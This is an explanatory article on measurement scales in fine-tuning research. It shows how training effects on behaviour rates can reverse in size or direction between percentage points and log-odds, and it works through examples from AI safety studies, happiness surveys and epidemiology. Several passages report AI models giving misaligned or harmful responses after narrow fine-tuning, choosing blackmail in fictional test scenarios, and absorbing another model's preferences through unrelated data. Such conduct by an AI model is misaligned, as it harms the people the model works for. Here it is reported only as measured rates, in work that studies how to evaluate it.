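# When the Sign of a Training Effect Depends on Measuring in Probability or in Log-Odds

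## Behaviour rates, log-odds and the three kinds of claim

Fine-tuning is extra training given to a language model after its main training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it responds. A developer might fine-tune a model to refuse to help with crimes. Researchers also fine-tune models to see what can go wrong. In work on emergent misalignment, they train a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, and then look for harmful responses to prompts unrelated to code.

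Researchers usually measure the effect of training with a behaviour rate, which is the share of the model's responses, on a stated set of prompts, that show a given behaviour. They describe the effect as a change from the baseline rate, the behaviour rate before the training under study. Subtracting the baseline rate from the new rate gives a percentage-point difference, but many statisticians convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting. The two methods can rank two training effects in opposite orders, even though they start from the same counts. When changes are averaged over many prompts, one method can show an increase in a behaviour while the other shows a decrease.

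### How researchers obtain a rate

Measuring a behaviour rate requires a set of prompts, one or more responses to each, and a grader. For example, *SafeStart* (2026), a study of running models with some of their internal components switched off, generated one response to each of 472 requests and used a second model, Llama Guard 3 8B, to label every response safe or harmful. The rate of harmful compliance is the share of responses labelled harmful.

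Models usually respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, so many fine-tuning studies sample several responses to each prompt. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gave 168 prompts to a model from its medical fine-tune and sampled eight responses to each. Of the 1,344 responses, 360 counted as misaligned, a rate of 26.8%.

A larger benchmark, EMERGE, shows how many decisions go into such a figure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, collected 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and generated ten responses to each free-form prompt. Two grader models from different families scored every response from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for the behaviour being tested. Only responses that scored above 50 for coherence counted, and those that scored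 below 30 on the behaviour scale counted as misaligned. The researchers kept a refusal in the total as a good response when refusing was right, as with requests for dangerous content, but dropped it when the question tested whether the model told the truth, because a refusal gives no answer to check.

Changing any of these decisions also changes the rate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports different absolute rates after moving the grader's cut-off for misalignment from 50 to 90, although the before-and-after pattern held across three tasks and four models. That is reassuring about those models, but it is an empirical finding that could have come out otherwise, since a new cut-off changes which responses count as misaligned. Rescaling from probability to log-odds changes only the scale on which the rate is expressed and leaves every response's label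 the same.

### Odds, log-odds and other rescalings

For a rate *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of responses that show the behaviour for each one that does not. A rate of 20% has odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a rate of 50%, negative below that and positive above, and they have no upper or lower limit.

| Rate | Odds | Log-odds | Approximate change in the rate when log-odds rise by 0.1 |
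|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.01 points |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 | 0.10 points |
| 2% | 0.0204 | −3.89 | 0.20 points |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | 0.90 points |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.60 points |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2.50 points |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 1.60 points |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 0.90 points |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 0.10 points |

A log-odds shift is the log-odds after training minus the log-odds before it. It equals the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the odds after training divided by the odds before. A small change in percentage points can be a larger log-odds shift than a big one. In the table, going from 0.1% to 1%, a rise of 0.9 percentage points, is a shift of 2.31, while going from 10% to 50%, a rise of 40 percentage points, is a shift of 2.20.

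The last column comes from a short piece of calculus. If *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), then d*L*/d*p* = 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*) = 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Turned over, this means that a small log-odds shift *d* changes the rate by about

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, where it equals one quarter, and shrinks towards zero at either end, so the same shift in log-odds changes the rate much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Gelman and Hill (2007), in their textbook chapter *Logistic regression*, show that adding 0.4 to the log-odds takes a rate from 50% to 60%, but only from 90% to 93%, or from 7% to 10%. The approximation works only for small shifts. For a shift of −1.69 from a rate of 10%, the formula gives a fall of about 15 points, which would put the rate below zero, while the true fall is 8 points.

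When a rate *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the odds are nearly the rate itself and a log-odds shift is nearly the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* (2021) argues that equal differences in log-odds generally feel comparable in importance, such as a rise from 10% to 12% and one from 50% to 55%, which are both shifts of about 0.2. That intuition may not hold at very low rates, since not everyone will find a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% comparable to a rise from 50% to 67%, which is about the same log-odds shift.

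Some fine-tuning studies already report in log-odds. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether a model picks up another model's preferences by training on its seemingly unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. About 0.06% of one model's responses named Donald Trump after control training, compared with about 78% after training on data from a Trump-favouring model. The researchers reported a log-odds ratio of about 8.6 and warned that its size depends heavily on the baseline. A rise from 11% to 89% is also 78 points, but its log-odds shift is only 4.2.

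A monotone rescaling applies a strictly increasing function to a rate. Log-odds are one example, and the logarithm and square root of a rate are others. A monotone rescaling keeps rates in the same order but can change the distances between them. The function *p*(1 − *p*) is not a monotone rescaling, because it rises until *p* reaches 50% and then falls.

Domingues and colleagues used yet another measure. They considered raw differences not directly comparable across behaviours whose baseline rates were far apart (deception began at 46% to 70%, depending on the model), so they divided each rise by the room left above the baseline. This headroom-normalised shift is (*after* − *before*)/(1 − *before*). Gelman and Hill's three examples come out quite differently on it:

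| Change in rate | Percentage points | Log-odds shift | Headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 10% | 3 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 93% | 3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The three changes are equal in log-odds, but the change in the middle is the largest by the first measure and the change at the top is the largest by the last.

### What researchers claim from these rates

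The choice of scale doesn't affect the simplest kind of claim, that one rate rose or fell. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, includes a test on unsafe prompts that closely resemble safe ones. The original model refused 59.0% of them and the fine-tuned model 17.0%. This is a fall in percentage points, in log-odds and on every other monotone rescaling, because such a rescaling keeps the order of any two numbers. A claim with this property is scale-free, though it can still be wrong, for instance if the sample was small or the grader was poor.

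Claims about an average over prompts are less secure, because the direction of the change can depend on the scale. With ten responses per prompt, each prompt has its own rate, and some may be near zero while others are near 100%. An analyst can pool all the responses and rescale the single pooled rate, which preserves the direction, or rescale each prompt's rate and average the results. If some prompts' rates rose and none fell, the average rose on every scale. If some rose and others fell, the average may rise in percentage points and fall in log-odds on the same data, so the analyst has to check the individual prompts. The EMERGE leaderboard uses a similar kind of average. It ranks models by a mean of headroom-normalised shifts across behaviours and training sets, and a mean of raw differences could in principle rank them differently.

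Another kind of claim is that one training effect was larger than another. Examples are "the training worked better on model A than on model B" and "the training generalised weakly", which compares the effect on familiar prompts with the effect on new ones. Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. Claims about interactions are scale-free only if the four rates involved meet a certain condition, and many published comparisons are of a kind that may not meet it.

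Psychologists met this problem decades ago. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which recall drops faster over time in one condition than in the other. Loftus drew four increasing curves that might link memory quality to the probability of a correct response. Under two of the curves, memory quality also declined faster in the same condition. Under another it declined equally fast in both conditions, and under the last it declined more slowly in the condition where recall dropped faster.

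The two scales can also disagree in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reproduces lung cancer risks from a study of smoking and asbestos. Among people without asbestos exposure, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers; among exposed people, it was 0.67% and 4.50%. Smoking therefore had a much larger effect in the exposed group when measured in probability (an increase of 3.83 percentage points, against 0.84) but a smaller effect when measured in odds (a factor of 7.0, against 8.7).

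Fine-tuning results can follow the same pattern. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts at the AI company Anthropic to stop its Claude models from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional test scenarios. Training on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios cut the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Both effects start from 22%, so the second is larger on any scale.

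A separate experiment in the same work used documents about the company's written principles for Claude, together with fictional stories, and reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This drop is larger than the fall from 22% to about 3% in percentage points (46 against 19), but smaller in log-odds (−2.07 against −2.21). The reversal is fragile, because if "about 3%" stands for 3.5%, the second shift becomes −2.05 and the first drop is larger on both scales. The two experiments also used different evaluations, so the ranking itself means little.

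### A running example

An invented case with rounder numbers avoids those complications. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then measures how often it still complies with them, both on prompts like those in the training data and on new kinds of prompts.

| Prompts | Before | After | Percentage-point difference | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training prompts | 50% | 20% | −30 | −1.39 |
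| New | 10% | 2% | −8 | −1.69 |

Harmful compliance fell on both sets of prompts on every scale, but how the two falls compare depends on the scale. In percentage points, the fall was almost four times as large on the familiar prompts, with 300 fewer harmful responses per thousand requests, compared with 80 fewer on the other set. A researcher who reports these figures will probably write that the safety training generalised weakly.

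A second researcher could object that a rate that starts at 10% cannot fall by 30 points. The odds of harmful compliance fell by a factor of 4 on the familiar prompts and by a factor of 5.4 on the new ones. If the log-odds on the new prompts had shifted only as much as on the familiar ones, the rate would have fallen to 2.7%, but it fell to 2%. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (2019), a study of flexible behaviour, also compared changes from unequal baselines by their log-odds ratios, on the reasoning that a probability is a bounded expression of an unbounded underlying process. On this view, the training generalised strongly, and perhaps had an even larger effect on the new prompts than on the familiar ones. The two researchers have the same four rates but disagree about whether the training generalised weakly or strongly.

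## When an average over prompts rises on one scale and falls on another

The two researchers in the running example at least agree on the direction of the effect, because they have a single pooled rate for each set of prompts. If they averaged over prompt-level rates instead, they might disagree on the direction too, because the average can rise on one scale and fall on the other.

### A reversal with two prompts

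Suppose a developer tests a model on just two prompts, before and after some further training, and measures how often it complies harmfully.

| | Before | After | Percentage-point difference | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 50% | 60% | +10 | +0.41 |
| Prompt B | 1% | 0.1% | −0.9 | −2.31 |
| Average | 25.5% | 30.05% | +4.55 | −0.95 |

The average rate rises by 4.55 percentage points. With a thousand responses to each prompt, the total number of harmful responses rises from 510 to 601. The average log-odds fall by 0.95, because the tenfold drop on prompt B is more than five times as large in log-odds as the rise on prompt A. The average of the square roots of the rates barely changes, going from 0.4036 to 0.4031.

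The drop on prompt B can be smaller than tenfold. Any fall from 1% to below 0.67% outweighs the rise on prompt A in log-odds but barely affects the average rate. Telling 1% from 0.67% takes thousands of responses, though. A study with ten responses per prompt would usually find no harmful responses to prompt B in either round of testing.

If the developer pools the responses before converting to log-odds, the log-odds rise by 0.23. The same responses can therefore give a log-odds shift of +0.23 or −0.95, and a reader who sees only "log-odds shift" can't tell which one the developer calculated.

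### The condition for a rise on every scale

The average over prompts rises on every scale exactly when the distribution of rates after training has first-order stochastic dominance over the distribution before training. This means that for every threshold, the share of prompts with rates at or below it is no larger after training than before, and for at least one threshold it is smaller. On a graph of these shares against the threshold, the cumulative curve for after training never goes above the one for before training.

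In the two-prompt example the curves cross:

| Threshold | Share of prompts at or below it, before | Share at or below it, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 100% | 50% |

The average rises under every monotone rescaling exactly when the after-training distribution dominates. The proof has two halves.

For the first half, suppose there are *n* prompts and dominance holds. Sort the rates before training from lowest to highest, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and sort the rates after training separately, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. At least *i* of the after-training rates are at or below *q*ᵢ, so by dominance at least *i* of the before-training rates are too, and therefore *p*ᵢ ≤ *q*ᵢ. Since the two distributions differ, the inequality is strict for at least one *i*. A strictly increasing function *f* preserves these inequalities, so *f*(*q*ᵢ) is at least *f*(*p*ᵢ) for every *i* and larger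 for at least one. The average of *f* therefore rises.

For the other half, suppose that dominance fails. If the two sorted lists are identical, the average stays the same on every scale. Otherwise there is some threshold *t* with more prompts at or below it after training than before. Take a rescaling that jumps at this threshold:

*f*(*x*) = *εx* if *x* ≤ *t*, and *f*(*x*) = 1 + *εx* if *x* > *t*,

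where *ε* is a small positive number. The average of *f* over the prompts is the share of prompts above *t* plus *ε* times the average rate. The share above *t* has fallen by at least 1/*n*, while the average rate can't have risen by more than 1. With *ε* = 1/(2*n*), the fall is bigger than the rise, so the average goes down on this scale. An average that rises on every scale therefore requires dominance.

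Researchers use something close to this jump whenever they count the prompts on which a model misbehaves more than, say, 5% of the time. If dominance holds, that count stays the same or rises, whatever the threshold.

Dominance always holds when some prompts' rates rise and none fall, but it can also hold when some fall. If one prompt goes from 20% to 50% and another from 40% to 30%, the sorted rates go from 20% and 40% to 30% and 50%. The average therefore rises on every scale, even though training lowered the rate on the second prompt.

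If the curves cross, some rescaling reverses the direction of the average change, but it may be one that nobody would use. If prompt B had fallen only from 1% to 0.9%, the curves would still cross, but the average would rise on both scales, by 4.95 percentage points and by 0.15 in log-odds. An analyst who finds a crossing therefore needs to ask how strange a rescaling has to be to reverse the direction. Economists have studied this question for a decade using happiness surveys.

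### The dispute over happiness scales

Many surveys ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of two groups or two years. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argued that such data almost never support the comparison. Each answer covers a range of some underlying feeling, and researchers can infer only the order of the ranges. Any monotone rescaling of the feeling fits the answers equally well, and the ranking of two averages holds under all such rescalings only if one distribution stochastically dominates the other.

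One of their examples shows how demanding this is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B chose the lowest answer less often than group A and the highest answer more often. To estimate average happiness, Bond and Lang assumed that happiness follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, in each group, and they set the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1. Group B then has the higher average (0.61 against 0.50) but also the larger spread (0.42 against 0.36). Because of the larger spread, the two cumulative curves cross at about the 14th percentile. A larger share of group B than of group A falls below any level lower than the crossing. Stretching this part of the scale far enough gives group A the higher average without changing any survey answers.

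Bond and Lang proved that, for normal, logistic and similar distributions, some rescaling always reverses the order of two averages unless the two spreads are exactly equal, and spreads estimated from real data never are. In the published version of *The sad truth about happiness scales* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2019), they reported reversing standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research, using rescalings they considered plausible.

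The main reply came from Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* They kept to the answers that people gave and asked what happens when an analyst changes the numbers attached to them. If the categories have the values *h*₁ < *h*₂ < … < *h*ᴿ, the change in the average is

−[(*h*₂ − *h*₁) × Δ*S*₁ + (*h*₃ − *h*₂) × Δ*S*₂ + …],

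where Δ*S*ₖ is the change in the share of people in category *k* or below. Relabelling alters the gaps between categories, but every gap stays positive. The sign is therefore safe exactly when all the cumulative shares move the same way, which is the dominance condition again. In the example above, the share in the bottom category is 20% in group A and 19% in group B, and the share in the bottom two is 80% and 72%. Both are lower in group B, so no relabelling can put group A ahead.

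Bond and Lang's reversal of the same example depends on differences in happiness among people who gave the same answer, which they take from the tail of an assumed curve. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative because the answers give no evidence that the tails behave that way. Bond and Lang can respond that an analyst who ignores the tails also assumes something, namely that people who give the same answer are equally happy on average in both groups.

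In other cases the distributions of the answers themselves cross, so the direction of the average depends on how the answers are scored. The Easterlin paradox is the finding that average happiness does not rise in the long run as a country gets richer. As US income per person grew between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. Kaiser and Vendrik calculated that the small downward trend in average happiness turns upward if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". In the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) had already found a similar turning point by their own method, with each step roughly half the size of the one below it.

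The two pairs of researchers agree about where the sign changes, and Kaiser and Vendrik accept that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible for a question with three answers. They disagree about whether rescaling can produce a statistically significant upward trend. Bond and Lang obtained one with a more extreme rescaling, while Kaiser and Vendrik found that no relabelling of the three answers could produce one.

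The sceptic's position is harder to defend when a survey has more answer options. On a scale from 0 to 10, an exponential rescaling of the kind Bond and Lang use can make the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Kaiser and Vendrik think it very unlikely that people use the scale this way, though their argument for this rests partly on introspection.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) measures how unevenly a rescaling spaces the answers, instead of relying on introspection. With the total length of the scale held fixed, *C* is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole length. For any published result, a computer can then search for the rescaling with the lowest *C* that reverses it. A result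 that reverses at 0.05 is fragile, while one that reverses only at 0.6 requires people to use the scale very unevenly. For a three-answer question with steps in the ratio 2.11 to 1, *C* is 0.36.

To find out which values of *C* are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur ran several experiments with eleven-point scales. In one, they told half the participants to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with the other half's. In another, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and later gave it in feet and inches. In a third, people used sliders to show how far apart they took the answers to be. The methods differed on which steps were wide and which were narrow, but most gave a *C* between about 0.1 and 0.2. Kaiser and Lepinteur used the average from the sliders, 0.15 to 0.20, as their guide to plausible rescalings. Very few people had a *C* above 0.5.

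They then re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain 28,522 estimated effects. Some rescaling could reverse the sign of about 60% of these effects, but only about 25% reversed under rescalings within the plausible range. Most of the 28,522 effects are those of control variables that the original researchers never discussed. Among the effects they did discuss and that were significant at the 5% level, almost none reversed within the plausible range.

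The sizes of effects were much less robust to rescaling than their directions. Researchers often divide the effect of unemployment by the effect of income to estimate how much money would make up for losing a job. Averaged across studies, this ratio could be anywhere from −2 to −5 under plausible rescalings, so the choice of scale matters a great deal when comparing the sizes of effects. Bond and Lang were right that reversals are usually possible, but that possibility rarely matters for the direction of a well-measured effect.

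### What carries over to prompts

The dominance condition also applies to prompt-level rates, since the proof needs only two lists of numbers. The deeper scepticism about happiness does not apply, because a probability has a fixed unit. A rise of ten percentage points means that 100 more responses per thousand show the behaviour, whether the rate started at 5% or at 50%. When every prompt is equally common, the average rate is the share of all responses that show the behaviour, so the 4.55-point rise in the two-prompt example means the model gives more harmful responses, even though the average log-odds fell.

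The happiness problem also arises when a researcher treats the rate as a sign of something unobserved, such as the strength of a model's tendency to comply. Nobody knows the unit of such a tendency, so Bond and Lang's objection applies to a claim that it rose on average across prompts whenever the curves cross.

With ten responses per prompt, a prompt with a true rate of 1% and one with a true rate of 0.01% will both usually show zero out of ten. The average log-odds depends heavily on how the true rates are spread among such prompts, and an analyst who fits a smooth curve to estimate that spread is relying on the curve's shape where there are hardly any data.

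The measure *C* roughly indicates how much converting rates to log-odds distorts them. For rates spaced evenly from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, *C* is 0.17, which is about as uneven as people's use of survey scales. If the rates are instead 0.1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 99.9%, *C* rises to 0.40. So when the average rate and the average log-odds move in opposite directions, the prompts to check first are those near 0% or 100%. Kaiser and Lepinteur's plausible range doesn't show which scale is right here, because it describes people filling in questionnaires and there is no comparable experiment on language models.

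Kaiser and Lepinteur also mention comparing medians as a way around the problem. With an odd number of prompts, the median is the rate of an actual prompt, so if it rises, it rises on every scale. But the median ignores how far the other prompts move. A safety researcher who cares about a few prompts with very high rates of harmful compliance would learn nothing about them from the median.

### Why pooling shrinks the log-odds shift

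Even when every prompt moves in the same direction, the size of the log-odds shift depends on whether the analyst pools the responses first. Epidemiologists know this problem well from studies that combine different groups of patients. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, illustrate it with an invented population of two equally large groups:

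| | Without treatment | With treatment | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 2.67 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.67 |
| Both together | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 2.25 |

The treatment multiplies the odds by 2.67 in each group but by only 2.25 in the population as a whole. A measure is collapsible if a value that is the same in every group is also the value for the groups combined. In this example, the percentage-point difference is collapsible but the odds ratio is not. The comparison is still sound, because the two groups are equally large with and without treatment. Greenland and colleagues stress that neither odds ratio is biased. The ratio of 2.67 describes the effect within each group and 2.25 describes the effect on the population, so it is a mistake to use one as an estimate of the other.

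The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose that training raises the log-odds of a behaviour by the same small amount *d* on every prompt. Each rate *p* then rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, as the previous section showed, so the pooled rate *P* rises by *d* times the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Converting this rise back into log-odds means dividing it by *P*(1 − *P*). The average of *p*(1 − *p*) equals *P*(1 − *P*) minus the variance of the prompt-level rates, which gives

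pooled shift ≈ *d* × [1 − variance of the rates / (*P*(1 − *P*))].

If all prompts have the same rate, the variance is zero and the pooled shift equals *d*. The more the rates differ, the smaller the pooled shift. The formula is meant for small shifts, but it also works well for the epidemiology example. The untreated rates of 60% and 20% have a variance of 0.04, and *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.24, so the factor is 0.83. The within-group shift is 0.98, the logarithm of 2.67. Multiplying it by this factor gives a predicted pooled shift of 0.82, and the true value is 0.81.

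The shrinkage can be drastic when the prompts are more varied. The next table compares two sets of prompts, and training raises the log-odds by exactly 1.0 on every prompt in both. In the uniform set, all the prompts start at 50%. In the split set, half start at log-odds of −4 (a rate of 1.8%) and half at +4 (98.2%).

| | Pooled rate before | Pooled rate after | Pooled log-odds shift | Average prompt-level shift |
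|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform set | 50% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split set | 50% | 52.0% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

In the split set, the low prompts rise from 1.8% to 4.7% and the high ones from 98.2% to 99.3%. Neither increase changes the pooled rate much.

This can easily be mistaken for weak generalisation. Suppose training shifts the log-odds by 1.00 on every prompt. The uniform set resembles the training data, and the split set contains new kinds of request, some of which the model nearly always refuses and some of which it nearly always grants. A researcher who sees only the pooled rates finds a log-odds shift of 1.00 on the familiar prompts and 0.08 on the new ones, and concludes that the training hardly generalised. The researcher may not suspect a problem of scale, because both sets started at 50% and the comparison already uses log-odds.

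The conclusion would be right as a claim about numbers of responses. The pooled rate rose by 23 points on the familiar prompts and by 2 points on the new ones, and a developer who wants to know how much the model's overall conduct changed should report those increases. The conclusion would be wrong only as a claim about how far the training shifted the model's log-odds on a typical prompt.

Pooling can also make generalisation look better than it was. Greenland and colleagues note that when all the groups share the same odds ratio, the pooled odds ratio is always closer to 1, provided that the mix of groups is the same with and without treatment, the groups differ in their rates, and the treatment has some effect. If the training-like prompts are more varied than the new ones, pooling therefore shrinks the shift on them more, and the new prompts seem to respond relatively well.

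Researchers need several responses to each prompt to tell these cases apart. A study with one response to each request, like *SafeStart*, gives a pooled rate but doesn't show how the rate varies between prompts. A pooled rate of 50% could come from prompts that all have a rate of 50%, or from prompts of which half always produce the behaviour and half never do. Even ten responses give only a rough rate for each prompt, and chance makes the observed rates look more varied than the true ones. Hierarchical models, which estimate the rates of all the prompts together, can correct for this.

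Percentage points have the advantage that the pooled difference equals the average of the prompt-level differences, but only if each prompt contributes the same share of the responses before and after training. Discarding incoherent responses can break this condition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 90% of its responses to one prompt and 10% of its responses to another, and training changes neither rate. With 100 usable responses to each prompt, the pooled rate is 50%. If the trained model then answers the second prompt incoherently half the time, and the grader removes those answers, 95 of the remaining 150 responses show the behaviour. The pooled rate rises to 63%, although neither prompt's rate has changed. This is confounding, a true bias, and changing the scale does not remove it. Averaging the two prompts' rates with equal weight removes it and gives 50% before and after training.

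## Testing whether one training effect is larger than another

To claim that training had a larger effect on one set of prompts than on another, a researcher needs four rates, one before and one after training for each set. Call them *a*₀ and *a*₁ for set A, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ for set B. A and B could also be two models or two kinds of training. On a scale *g*, the interaction is

[*g*(*a*₁) − *g*(*a*₀)] − [*g*(*b*₁) − *g*(*b*₀)].

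A positive interaction means that the rate rose more on A than on B, or fell less. Some interactions keep their sign under every monotone rescaling, and an analyst can identify them from the order of the four rates.

### The nesting test

Rearranging the terms gives

[*g*(*a*₁) + *g*(*b*₀)] − [*g*(*a*₀) + *g*(*b*₁)],

so the interaction compares the pair {*a*₁, *b*₀} with the pair {*a*₀, *b*₁}. Each bracket is twice the average of two rescaled rates, which means that the dominance condition from the previous section applies. The interaction is positive on every scale exactly when {*a*₁, *b*₀} is at least as high as {*a*₀, *b*₁} in both its larger and its smaller member, and higher in one of them. It is negative on every scale when the same holds with the pairs swapped. If the pairs are identical, it is zero on every scale. This happens only when A and B start at the same rate and end at the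 same rate, or when neither rate changes.

In all other cases, one pair has the higher top rate but the lower bottom rate. Some rescalings then make the interaction positive and others make it negative. The interaction is also removable, meaning that some rescaling makes it zero. If it is positive on scale *g* and negative on scale *h*, any weighted average of *g* and *h* is also a monotone rescaling, and with the right weights the interaction is zero.

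When the rate rises on A and falls on B, the interaction is scale-free, because every monotone rescaling keeps both directions. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that might increase a trait in one environment and decrease it in another.

When both rates move the same way, the interaction is scale-free only if one before-to-after interval contains the other. Suppose that both rates rose and that A's interval contains B's, so that *a*₀ ≤ *b*₀ < *b*₁ ≤ *a*₁. The rise on A is then

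[*g*(*b*₀) − *g*(*a*₀)] + [*g*(*b*₁) − *g*(*b*₀)] + [*g*(*a*₁) − *g*(*b*₁)].

The middle term is the rise on B, and the other two terms can't be negative. So the rise on A is larger on every scale, unless the two intervals coincide.

If neither interval contains the other, one of them sits lower. Suppose *a*₀ < *b*₀ and *a*₁ < *b*₁. Then *a*₀ is the lowest of the four rates and *b*₁ is the highest. They belong to the same pair, so neither pair dominates. The effect on A is larger on a scale that stretches the bottom end enough, and the effect on B is larger on one that stretches the top end enough. Any part that the two intervals share adds equally to both effects, so it cancels out. The same reasoning applies when both effects are decreases. We can call this check the nesting test.

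| Set A | Set B | Intervals | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 30% to 50% | A contains B | A, on every scale |
| 20% to 60% | 20% to 50% | A contains B, with equal baselines | A, on every scale |
| 20% to 60% | 40% to 75% | They overlap, but neither contains the other | Depends on the scale |
| 5% to 10% | 40% to 60% | Separate | Depends on the scale |

An analyst who checked only percentage points and log-odds would wrongly conclude from the third row that the effect on A is larger on every scale. The change on A is larger on both of those scales (40 points against 35, and 1.79 against 1.50), but the headroom-normalised shift is larger on B (0.58 against 0.50). That shift equals 1 − (1 − *after*)/(1 − *before*), so it ranks effects in the same order as differences in −ln(1 − *p*). Because −ln(1 − *p*) is a monotone rescaling of *p*, the nesting test covers this measure. The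 test also covers ratios of rates, which correspond to differences in ln *p*.

Comparing the size of a rise with the size of a fall also requires the nesting test. Suppose the rate rises from 20% to 60% on A and falls from 95% to 80% on B. Whichever scale is used, training raised the behaviour on A and lowered it on B. But whether the rise was larger than the fall depends on the scale, because the intervals are separate and so neither contains the other.

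The rescaling that reverses a ranking may be ordinary. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver with 100 kilometres to cover. Driving 10 kilometres per hour faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 kilometres per hour, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60.

### The running example

In the running example, harmful compliance fell from 50% to 20% on the familiar prompts and from 10% to 2% on the new ones. These intervals do not overlap, so the claim that training worked better on the familiar prompts is removable. For example, if we measure compliance as the log-odds plus 1.4 times the rate, both falls equal 1.81. There is little reason to choose this scale for its own sake, but it combines the two that the researchers prefer. Collecting more responses would not settle their disagreement, since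 it would only measure the same four rates more precisely.

The effect on the familiar prompts would have been larger on every scale if compliance on the new prompts had fallen from 40% to 25%. It would also have been larger on every scale if compliance on the new prompts had fallen from 10% to 2%, as it did, but compliance on the familiar prompts had fallen from 50% to 2% or lower.

The earlier comparison from *Teaching Claude Why*, between a fall from 65% to 19% and one from 22% to about 3%, also fails the test. The intervals overlap between 19% and 22%, but neither contains the other, so which fall is larger would depend on the scale even with exact rather than rounded figures.

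### Changes early and late in training

Researchers sometimes test a model at several points during training and report that a behaviour changed faster late in training than early. If the rate rose throughout, this claim always depends on the scale, because the early range of rates ends where the late range begins, so neither can contain the other.

Suppose the rate of some behaviour is 1% at the start of training, 10% halfway through and 40% at the end. The change accelerated in percentage points, from 9 in the first half to 30 in the second, but slowed in log-odds, from 2.40 to 1.79.

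Testing the model at more points does not settle which training effect is larger. If the rate rises at every step, an analyst can build a scale that assigns 0 to the first rate, 1 to the second, 2 to the third and so on, and fills in the values between them. On that scale the behaviour rises by the same amount at each step, however abrupt the original curve looked. This matters for disputes about whether models acquire abilities suddenly.

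A claim that the rate rose and later fell is scale-free because the two changes go in opposite directions. Some comparisons between models over the same part of training are also scale-free. For example, if the rate goes from 5% to 40% in one model and from 10% to 30% in another, the first model changed more on any scale.

### Loftus's argument about memory

Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall drops more in the condition where it starts out worse. Loftus considered three conclusions: that memory is better in one condition, that it declines with time, and that forgetting is faster in the worse condition. The first two hold if a higher probability of recall always reflects better memory. The third compares two differences, so it also depends on the shape of the curve that links memory to recall. In Loftus's figure, recall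 in the worse condition starts below where recall in the better condition ends, so the two conditions cover separate intervals of recall.

Knowing something about the curve's shape can support some claims. Loftus considered curves that flatten as they rise, so each further gain in memory adds less to the probability of recall. On such a curve, if one of two drops lies higher on the probability scale and is at least as large in percentage points, it also reflects a larger loss of memory. This inference does not hold in general for S-shaped curves, because they steepen at the bottom and flatten at the top.

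The curve that plots rates against log-odds is S-shaped, and below 50% it gets steeper as the rate rises. A change of a given number of percentage points is therefore larger in log-odds at lower rates. So if all four rates are below 50% and the change at lower rates is at least as large in percentage points as the other, it is also larger in log-odds. This rule does not settle the running example, because the change at lower rates is the smaller one in percentage points.

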